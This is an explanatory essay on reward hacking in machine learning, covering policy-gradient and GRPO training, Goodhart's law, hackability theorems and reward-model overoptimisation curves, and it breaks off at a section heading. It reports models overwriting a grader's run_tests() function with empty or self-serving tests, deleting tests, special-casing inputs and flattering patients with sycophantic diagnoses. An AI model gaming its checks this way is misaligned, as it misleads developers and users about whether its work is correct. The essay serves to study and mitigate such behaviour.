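# Why optimising a proxy produces reward hacks and shortcuts, and what penalty terms can do about them

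## Proxy objectives, reward hacks and shortcuts

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a machine-learning model a high score in training without achieving what its designers wanted. Training adjusts the model to raise a score that the designers can compute, which is usually a proxy for what they want. If some behaviour raises the score without serving the designers' goal, the model can learn that behaviour.

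In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. A program earned 3.0 points if it passed every test and another 0.5 if it compiled as valid Python. The prompt named `run_tests()` as the function that would grade the answer. If the model's answer defined its own function with that name, Python ran it instead of the grader's, so the real tests never ran.

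The model learned to write such functions, although nobody had prompted or fine-tuned it to cheat. Some of its replacement tests were a single `return` or `pass`, which checks nothing. Others printed values without comparing them with the right answers, checked only the easy examples in the problem statement, or tested for the wrong output that the model's own program produced. A program that passed its own replacement tests earned 3.5 points, the same as a correct solution.

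The *intended goal* was a program that solves the exercise. The *proxy objective*, the measurable score that training optimised instead, was the sum of points for passing and compiling. The *loophole*, the flaw in the task or its grading that made the trick possible, was that a submitted program could overwrite the grader. The *true reward* is the score that would measure the intended goal exactly. Wong and colleagues could approximate it because they had built the loophole themselves. They also checked the model's programs against the original tests, and counted a program as a reward hack if it passed its own replacement tests but failed the original ones. A developer who does not know that a loophole exists does not have this second measurement.

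Even the original tests are only a proxy for a correct fix. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of models that repair faults in public software projects, describes the usual setup, in which hidden tests fail before the repair and pass after it. Instead of fixing the fault, a model can pass by deleting tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, or making the program exit early and report success.

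### How a score changes behaviour

A neural network computes its output using its parameters, which are often billions of numbers. *Gradient descent* is the standard way to set them. For each parameter, the training software calculates a slope, which is how much the error would change if that parameter increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The software moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the calculation on new data. When the goal is to raise a score, it moves the parameters in the direction that increases the score.

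Test results have no useful slope. A program passes or fails, and a tiny change to its text does not make it pass slightly more. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning avoids the difficulty by working with probabilities. It treats the model as a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, and those probabilities do change smoothly with the parameters. Training then runs in a loop:

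1. Sample several *rollouts*, complete attempts at a task, from the current policy.
2. Score each rollout with the proxy objective.
3. Subtract from each reward the average reward of the attempts it is compared with. The result is the rollout's *advantage*.
4. Adjust the parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. Then sample again.

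The mathematics behind step 4 is short. Write $\tau$ for a rollout, $R(\tau)$ for its reward and $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ for its probability when the parameters are $\theta$. The quantity to raise is the expected reward, $J(\theta)=\sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$. Its gradient is $\sum_\tau \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$, and because $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, this equals

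$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\right].$$

The right-hand side is an average over rollouts, so a sample of rollouts is enough to estimate it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the formula as a direction multiplied by a score. Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)$ makes the rollout more likely, and the sign of the score determines whether they move that way or the opposite way. Replacing the reward with the advantage makes the estimate less noisy and leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided the average subtracted from the reward does not depend on the rollout in question.

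This formula uses only the size of the reward, not how the rollout earned it. A reward of 3.5 points therefore has the same effect whether the rollout solved the exercise or disabled the tests.

Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the average. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network for the purpose, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper one, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's own mean. For $G$ rollouts with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

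$$A_i = R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G).$$

Some versions, including the original one, also divide this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Wong and colleagues sampled sixteen rollouts for each problem. Suppose, with invented counts, that two solve the problem, one replaces the tests, and thirteen compile but fail. The first three each earn a reward of 3.5 and the other thirteen earn 0.5, so the mean reward is $(3\times3.5+13\times0.5)/16\approx1.06$ and the standard deviation is about 1.17.

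| Rollout | Number | Reward | Advantage | Advantage divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 2 | 3.5 | +2.44 | +2.08 |
| Replaced tests | 1 | 3.5 | +2.44 | +2.08 |
| Compiles but fails | 13 | 0.5 | −0.56 | −0.48 |

The update reinforces each rollout that replaced the tests exactly as strongly as each rollout that wrote a correct program, and it lowers the probability of the thirteen attempts that failed without cheating.

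*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) showed that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all attempts score alike, and proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. Under the scoring above, a rollout that is the only one of sixteen to pass has an advantage of +2.81 before the division and +3.87 after it. If eight of the sixteen pass, each passing rollout has an advantage of +1.50 before and +1.00 after. The division therefore increases the weight of a lone success from about 1.9 times that of one among eight to 3.9 times. On a very hard problem, that lone success may well be a hack.

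### Reward hacks, attractors and spurious shortcuts

A *reward hack* is behaviour that scores well on the proxy objective without achieving the intended goal. Behaviour can meet this definition even if the model does not represent it as cheating and nothing is technically broken. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them, as a reward hack. Wong and colleagues rewarded sycophancy in a medical chat task, which gave 1.0 point for an answer consistent with a physician's and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient's own suggested diagnosis. In a third task, they scored short biographies on the number of facts, the share of them that were true, and the quality of the writing, and the model learned to include more facts at the expense of accuracy.

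Some programs in the coding task were borderline cases because they overwrote the tests but would have passed the real ones anyway. Wong and colleagues put these in a separate category from reward hacks, which is consistent with the definition, since the programs solved the exercise. The update still makes overwriting more likely, because it acts on the whole rollout.

An *attractor* is a behaviour that updates pull the model towards because it scores above the average of the model's current behaviour. Correct solutions are attractors, but an attractor need not be the best-scoring behaviour. Suppose the model gives sixteen answers to one question in the medical task, again with invented counts. One agrees with the physician and scores 1, three agree with the patient's mistaken suggestion and score 0.5, and twelve are simply wrong and score 0. The mean is about 0.16, so each of the three sycophantic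 answers has an advantage of +0.34, compared with +0.84 for the single correct answer. If the model later answered most such questions correctly, the mean would rise above 0.5, and the same sycophantic answer would have a negative advantage and no longer be an attractor.

*Spurious shortcuts* are the counterpart of reward hacks in supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of inputs and their correct answers, or labels. A spurious shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, so it fails on new data. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its technicians used a portable machine for every patient with pneumonia and nobody else, and that machine prints a small mark in the corner of the image. A classifier that relies on the mark gets every training label right, but it is useless at another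 hospital where the mark is unrelated to the disease.

Reward hacks and spurious shortcuts both arise because training can score them as highly as the intended solution. The X-ray classifier's error depends only on whether its prediction matches the label, so relying on the mark reduces the error as well as detecting the diseased lung does. The coding model's reward depends only on the outcome of the tests that actually ran. *Coding or Cheating?* notes more generally that training reinforces whatever satisfies the reward, just as it would a real solution. The training signal distinguishes a hack or shortcut from the intended solution only if the data or the grader makes their scores differ. For example, the data could include an X-ray of pneumonia without the mark, or the grader could run a protected copy of its tests.

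The important difference between shortcuts and reward hacks is where the training data come from. *DeepSeekMath* writes supervised fine-tuning and GRPO as one formula, in which each example moves the parameters in the direction that makes it more likely, scaled by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is always 1 and people select the examples in advance. In GRPO, the coefficient comes from the advantage and the current policy generates the examples. The mark on the X-rays therefore stays equally common throughout training, whereas each update that makes a hack more likely also makes it more common in the next batch. A loophole has no effect if the policy never generates an output that exploits it.

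*DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of a method that trains a model on its own answers after discarding the wrong ones. One version drew all the answers from the model as it was before this training, while the other drew them from the model as it changed. The two did about equally well early on, when the models were still nearly identical, but the version with fresh answers was clearly ahead later. Feeding the changing model's answers back into its training helped in this case because the filter kept correct answers. If the grader has a loophole, the same feedback reinforces answers that exploit it.

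### Where the idea comes from

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), raised this worry as early as 1960 in his *Science* essay "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". He considered machines that learn to win games and asked what would happen if one learned war the same way. If the rules for scoring victory did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. He advised making quite sure that the purpose given to a machine is the purpose its makers really intend.

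In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart made a related point about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them as instruments of control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about British universities. Goodhart was writing about people and institutions, who may change their behaviour when the rules change. In machine learning, a measure can fail without any such reaction, because a search for high scores will find the places where the measure and the goal diverge if it samples them.

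*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought both strands into machine learning and listed reward hacking among five practical research problems. It uses the example of an office-cleaning robot, which might close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or make more messes if it is rewarded for each one it cleans. The paper also uses a cleaning robot to illustrate Goodhart's law. A robot that cleans well normally uses a lot of bleach, so bleach consumption looks like a reasonable measure, but a robot trained to maximise it might pour the bleach down the drain. Most of these examples were hypothetical, although learning systems had already exploited glitches to win video games. The paper's more lasting argument was that reward hacks have general causes and are not just mistakes by careless designers. These causes include goals that a system can observe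 only imperfectly and programs too complicated to be free of bugs. A mathematical definition of when a proxy is hackable followed in 2022.

The obvious fix is to subtract a *penalty term* from the objective when a specified unwanted property is present. The reward becomes $R(\tau)-\lambda h(\tau)$, where $h(\tau)$ is 1 if the rollout has the property and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. In the coding example above, subtracting 3 points from the rollout that replaced the tests cuts its reward to 0.5 and the group mean to about 0.88. Its advantage drops from +2.44 to −0.38, and that of each correct program rises to +2.63. This works only for a property that someone has thought to specify and can detect. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room. A designer can penalise broken vases, but may not be able to list everything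 else in the room that the robot could damage.

Some remedies change which behaviour scores well, either by adding a penalty or by closing the loophole. The agent-training system *Maco-RL* (2026) closed a loophole by isolating and restoring the test files, so that a model's edits could not affect its score. Other remedies leave the score alone and change what the optimiser can learn from. *Filtering*, for instance, drops suspect rollouts from the update, so that they push the policy neither towards nor away from the behaviour they contain.

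## Why a good proxy becomes a bad one under optimisation

A proxy can fail even without a loophole as obvious as tests the model can replace. Suppose a score tracks quality well across the answers a model ordinarily gives. Training pushes the model towards the highest-scoring answers, which are not ordinary ones. Some score highly because they are good and others because the grader misjudged them, and the proportion of each can change a great deal as scores rise.

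### Selecting on a noisy score

In the simplest model of a proxy, an answer's score $U$ is the sum of its true value $V$ and a grading error $E$. Let $V$ and $E$ be independent standard normal variables, which follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Answers that score $u$ then have an average true value of $u/2$, because $V$ and $E$ have the same distribution and so each accounts for half of the score on average.

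The score therefore overstates the answer's value by a factor of two, but choosing by score still helps. The best-scoring of 1,000 answers has a score of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3, while a random answer has an average value of 0. Choosing by true value would have given about 3.2. If the variances differ, the average value of answers with score $u$ is $u\,\sigma_V^2/(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2)$. With a noisier grader, average value rises more slowly with score, but it still rises.

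Now keep the error's mean at 0 and its variance at 1, but make very large errors more common. The density $g(e)=\frac{2}{\pi(1+e^2)^2}$ does this. Its tail shrinks like $1/e^4$, far more slowly than the normal tail, which shrinks like $e^{-e^2/2}$. The average true value at each score becomes:

| Score | Average value, normal error | Average value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
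| 3 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 0.20 |

An answer can score 10 with a value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a value of 0 and an error of 10. If both variables are normal, the even split is $e^{25}$ times as likely. With the heavy-tailed error, an error of 10 is only about 15 times rarer than an error of 5, while a value of 0 is still about 268,000 times more common than a value of 5. Almost every answer that scores 10 therefore has an ordinary value and a very large error.

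A short formula covers both cases. Let $f$ be the density of the scores and $\varphi$ the standard normal density of the values, so that $f(u)=\int\varphi(u-e)\,g(e)\,de$. Differentiating and using $\varphi'(v)=-v\varphi(v)$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=-\frac{d}{du}\log f(u).$$

With normal errors, $f$ is proportional to $e^{-u^2/4}$, and the formula gives an average value of $u/2$. With the heavy-tailed error, $f$ eventually shrinks like $u^{-4}$, so the average value falls towards 0 like $4/u$.

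At a score of 2, the heavy-tailed grader is better. Its variance comes largely from rare, huge errors, so its typical errors are smaller. A developer who compared the two graders on ordinary answers would therefore pick the one that fails at high scores. A loophole has a similar but more extreme effect. In the LeetCode experiment, the grader scored nearly all programs correctly but was off by three points on those that replaced the tests.

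*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines how badly optimisation goes wrong. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Tails also determine the outcome in a later theorem about KL penalties. What matters is how heavy the discrepancy's tail is compared with that of the true value. If the true value had a heavy tail and the discrepancy were normally distributed, the highest scores would come almost entirely from true value.

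When a proxy's error is independent of true quality, a better answer always has a better chance of clearing any given score, so the answers above a threshold are never worse on average than a random answer. Heavy-tailed error can eliminate all the gains from selection, but making the selected answers worse than random requires a different mechanism.

### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated at least four such mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

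*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when the proxy is the true value plus error, so selecting for a high score also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. It describes this variant as apparently the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount the score. The $u/2$ above is such a discount.

In the *extremal* variant, optimisation pushes outputs outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were related. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may still give longer answers higher scores at lengths where more text no longer helps.

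The same feature can illustrate *causal* Goodhart. Long answers may be better only because informative answers tend to be long. In that case, padding an answer raises its score without making it more informative.

*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when a person or system actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. The small coding model that replaced its own tests has since done something close to adversarial Goodhart, whether or not it represented its actions as manipulation.

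The heavy-tailed example does not fit neatly into this scheme. Its error is independent of value at every score, which makes it regressional, yet the true value rises and then falls, as one would expect in the extremal case. The shape of the curve alone therefore cannot identify the cause. Gao and colleagues similarly conclude from their own data that a true reward that turns downwards means either unusually distributed noise or some other mechanism.

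### Proxies that no improvement can turn against the goal

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is safe however hard training pushes on it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied the mathematical definition needed to ask whether one exists. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected proxy reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

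$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the proxy and the true reward form an unhackable pair, as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not. Any improvement in the proxy adds at least 1 to the true reward, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1, so the true reward cannot fall. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone raises the proxy from 0 to 1 compared with cleaning the other two rooms, but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

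Even the first proxy fails once randomness is allowed. For example, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic on nine days out of ten gets an average proxy reward of 0.9 and an average true reward of 1.9. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, every day, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

The general result rests on the fact that expected reward is linear in how often a policy does each thing. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, counting later visits for less if the task discounts future reward. If $R(s,a)$ is the reward for each such visit, then

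$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a).$$

A policy's total reward is the sum of each reward multiplied by its visit count. We can therefore represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function as the direction in which the total reward rises fastest.

The stochastic policies fill a solid region of this space, so a policy inside it can move slightly in any direction the environment permits. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be two reward functions, scaled to unit vectors after removing any part that no policy can affect, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. A small step in the direction $r_1-r_2$ changes the first reward in proportion to $1-\cos\theta$ and the second in proportion to $-(1-\cos\theta)$, so the first rises and the second falls unless $\theta$ is zero.

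Over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them is constant, meaning every policy earns the same reward under it. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.) Neither case helps a designer, because a constant proxy provides no training signal and a proxy with the same ranking is as hard to write down as the true reward.

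The result still holds when we consider only policies that score nearly the best possible on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets contain a solid region. By contrast, Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, some proxy exists that is unhackable, not constant, and not merely a copy of the true ranking. In the finite environments they study, this covers the set of all deterministic policies. Only some infinite sets without a solid region permit such proxies. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so the policies it can represent do not fill a solid region either, and the theorem for solid regions does not strictly settle whether they permit such a proxy.

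The result is also much weaker than the claim that optimising any imperfect proxy ends badly, because it requires only one misordered pair of policies. Training may never come near that pair, and the loss of true reward may be tiny. The definition also counts harmless cases, such as a policy with a low proxy reward and a very high true one. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. They suggest counting only losses above some size, or weighting pairs by how likely training is to meet them. Later work instead defined hacking for proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Skalse and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, in which deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

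### Goals with missing features

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how severe the failure can be when a proxy counts only some of the things people care about. In its model, the world has $L$ attributes, people want more of each, and a resource constraint forces trade-offs between them. The proxy depends on fewer than $L$ of these attributes. Resources left in an omitted attribute don't raise the proxy, so a machine that maximises the proxy moves them elsewhere. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

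Their illustration is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement are 1 each and diversity and well-being are 7 each. True utility is then 16.

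As the recommender shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility first rises, peaking at 20 when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy is only 10 at that point and can go higher, so optimisation continues. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 and the other two attributes at 0. The proxy and the true utility then both equal about 14.1, which leaves the community worse off than before the optimisation began.

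The same proxy is good early and bad late because putting more resources into an attribute adds less utility as its level rises. This happens even without any grading error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra utility from a small increase divided by the resources it uses. Here it is $1/(2s)$ for an attribute at level $s$. At the start, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5, against about 0.07 for the two neglected attributes, so shifting resources towards revenue and engagement raises utility. When all four reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and any further shift in the same direction loses more utility than it gains.

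The loss in this example is modest because no attribute falls below 0. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns and rising costs are typical ways of meeting the first condition. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually drives utility arbitrarily low, whichever optimisation method the machine uses. Whether a real omission is disastrous therefore depends largely on how far the omitted attribute can fall, which the designer may not know.

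They also prove that two changes help. If the machine holds all the omitted attributes fixed, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in utility, although nobody knows how to enforce this for a long list of unnamed attributes. People can instead keep revising the proxy so that it always counts the attributes with the highest sensitivity. This guarantees improvement if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

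### Why the true reward turns downwards

We can also use visit counts to explain where the downturn begins. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) starts from the solid region of possible policies, which in a finite environment is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. Training on the proxy moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the region, this is the proxy's own direction, and if it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the direction of the true reward, both rewards rise. When the policy reaches a face, it can no longer move straight ahead, so it slides along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

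A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the proxy reward be $x+2y$ and the true reward $-x+2y$, which puts their directions about 53 degrees apart. Policies can reach any point with $x$ between −5 and 5 and $y$ between −2 and 2. Starting from $(0,0)$, training moves in the direction $(1,2)$ until it reaches the upper edge at $(1,2)$. By then the proxy has risen from 0 to 5 and the true reward from 0 to 3. From there only increasing $x$ can raise the proxy, so training moves along the edge to the corner $(5,2)$, where the proxy is 9 and the true reward is −1.

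Since each new face bends the path further from the proxy's own direction, later turns are riskier than early ones. The proxy's gain per unit of distance shrinks at the same time, and this gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose a designer believes that the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy. A step at an angle $\phi$ to the proxy could then be at an angle of up to $\phi+\theta$ to the true reward, and it could lower the true reward if that sum exceeds 90 degrees. This happens when $\cos\phi<\sin\theta$. The rule is therefore to stop at the first step for which

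$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}}-F^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin\theta\,\lVert R_1\rVert,$$

where $R_1$ is the proxy reward without the part that no policy can affect. In the flat example the threshold is about 1.79. The first stretch gains 2.24 per unit of distance and passes, while the slide along the edge gains only 1, so training stops at $(1,2)$ with the true reward at its peak.

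Karwowski and colleagues tested the account in small artificial environments such as grids, trees and random transition tables. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies of varying accuracy. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they sampled the rewards and does not estimate how often the true reward would fall with proxies that people design. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against every true reward within the angle, most of which would have kept rising.

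If the designer underestimates the angle, the guarantee fails and the policy can end up as bad as it would without early stopping. The method also requires visit counts, which are hard to estimate in large environments. It is more useful as an explanation than as a way to train language models.

### Measured curves for language models

The best-known measurements of the rise and fall come from Gao and colleagues, who worked with GPT-3 models at the AI company OpenAI in 2022. They studied what happens when a language model optimises a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score answers. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They defined its score as the true reward and called it the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3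 billion parameters on those labels.

They optimised each proxy in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling draws $n$ answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The alternative was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation. In both cases they measured how far the resulting policy $\pi$ had moved from the initial one by the *KL divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right],$$

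which is zero when the two policies are identical. For best-of-n it equals $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 when $n$ is 1,000. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and they also vary with the proxy's size and the amount of its training data.

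Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d^*=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. All the gains are gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, so the peak is at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gold reward is $\beta d^*$, and the gains are gone at $e\approx2.7$ times that distance. If a better reward model raises $\alpha/\beta$ from 3 to 4, the best-of-n peak moves from a distance of 1.5 to 2, while the reinforcement learning peak moves from about 7.4 to about 20 because it grows exponentially with $\alpha/\beta$.

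The value-plus-error model predicts the linear term $\alpha d$ when errors are normal. In that model, the best of $n$ answers has a true value of roughly $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is close to $d$ for large $n$. Gao and colleagues therefore read $\alpha$ as reflecting the regressional effect, and attributed the downturn, governed by $\beta$, mostly to the extremal one. This is an interpretation, since they chose the formulas by trying shapes until one fitted. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

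Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves turned down later and less steeply. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at nearly the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, so KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their training settings.

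The formula also suggests that collecting fresh preferences during training would help. If developers retrain the reward model $k$ times at equal distances, and the constants stay the same, the predicted reward rises by $\beta d\log k$ and the peak occurs $k$ times as far out. Such retraining is the language-model counterpart of revising an incomplete proxy as conditions change, but the study did not test it.

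Later work confirmed the general shape but left the exact formula less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Win rates judged by GPT-4 still rose and then fell, even with a correction for answer length. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in $d$, which Gao and colleagues used only for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so these results don't favour the logarithmic form.

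Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, gave a theory of the rise in true reward. They model true rewards as independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$, and compare the optimised policy with a base policy that chooses without information about reward. If the optimised policy has a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the base policy, its gain $\Delta$ in true reward satisfies $\Delta\le K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This bound grows with the square root of $K$, matching the growth that Gao and colleagues had observed.

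The amount of preference data sets a second limit. With $M$ comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all possible answers relevant to any one prompt, the full bound is

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the base policy cannot raise this ceiling. More data raises it only slowly, since collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies increasing the KL divergence by only about 2.3. Aouad and colleagues tested this form using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

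The bound explains the rise and a plateau but does not predict a fall. It also assumes normally distributed rewards, as this section's first example did at the start. The fall still occurs with newer models. In training runs from 2026, reward-model scores rose while quality declined.

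## How reinforcement learning turns a rare hack into the usual behaviour

Before training, a policy may hack in fewer than one answer in a thousand. Reinforcement learning can turn that hack into the policy's usual behaviour, because each hack the grader accepts makes the next one slightly more likely.

The earlier group of sixteen rollouts had two correct answers, one hack and thirteen failures. If an answer now earns 1 when the grader accepts it and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 3/16, or 0.1875. The hack and each correct answer therefore have an advantage of +0.8125, while each failure has −0.1875.

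### A growth model with two behaviours

One such update has little effect. To see how the effects build up, suppose the policy chooses between a hack, with probability $p$, and everything else. Let $\Delta R$ be the average reward of the hack minus the average reward of everything else. A single parameter sets the probability, the logit $\theta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Since $dp/d\theta=p(1-p)$, the gradient of the expected reward is

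$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=p(1-p)\,\Delta R.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but about 0.0009 when $p$ is 0.0009, so the push towards the hack is about 280 times weaker at the lower probability. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation in groups of sixteen reduces this ratio to about 140. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues derived the same factor for simple choice problems in *Ray Interference* (2019). They explained that the extra $p$ arises because the policy generates its own training data, so a behaviour it rarely tries contributes little to the update.

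If the parameter follows this gradient smoothly, the time needed to move between two logits is proportional to the change in $2\theta+e^{\theta}-e^{-\theta}$. Starting from 0.09%, the climb looks like this:

| Hack probability | Time elapsed, as a share of the time to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0% |
| 0.18% | 50% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 101.2% |

The first doubling of the hack's probability $p$ takes half of the total time, and the change is too small to notice in the average reward. The rise from 10% to 90% takes only about 2% of the time. Growth accelerates because doubling $p$ makes the hack appear twice as often in training, and a given increase in the logit then adds about twice as much probability. Wong and colleagues' coding model fits this general shape. It started with hacks in 0.09% of its answers, and hacking rose sharply after 80 to 100 training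 steps.

Real training uses samples, so the early phase depends on luck. At $p=0.0009$, a batch of 256 rollouts contains at least one hack with probability $1-0.9991^{256}$, or about one time in five. When a batch contains no hacks, the update changes the hack's probability only as a side effect of reinforcing something else. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode problems and found that the training settings and chance, as well as the starting hack rate, affected when hacking set in. A method that took the settings into account predicted the onset with a median error of 11.3%.

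Reward can rise suddenly when a model learns a legitimate skill, so a sudden rise is not in itself a sign of hacking. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found long plateaus followed by abrupt improvement on several programming tasks, including simulations of bouncing balls. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for mixtures of short and long problems, where reward on the longer ones stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly.

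A developer cannot tell from the reward alone whether a model is exploiting a loophole. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) used a score that goes up when a model needs less of its reasoning to earn the reward. Under two reinforcement learning algorithms, the score rose sharply as models began to exploit a loophole and stayed flat for models that did not.

### Competition with correct answers

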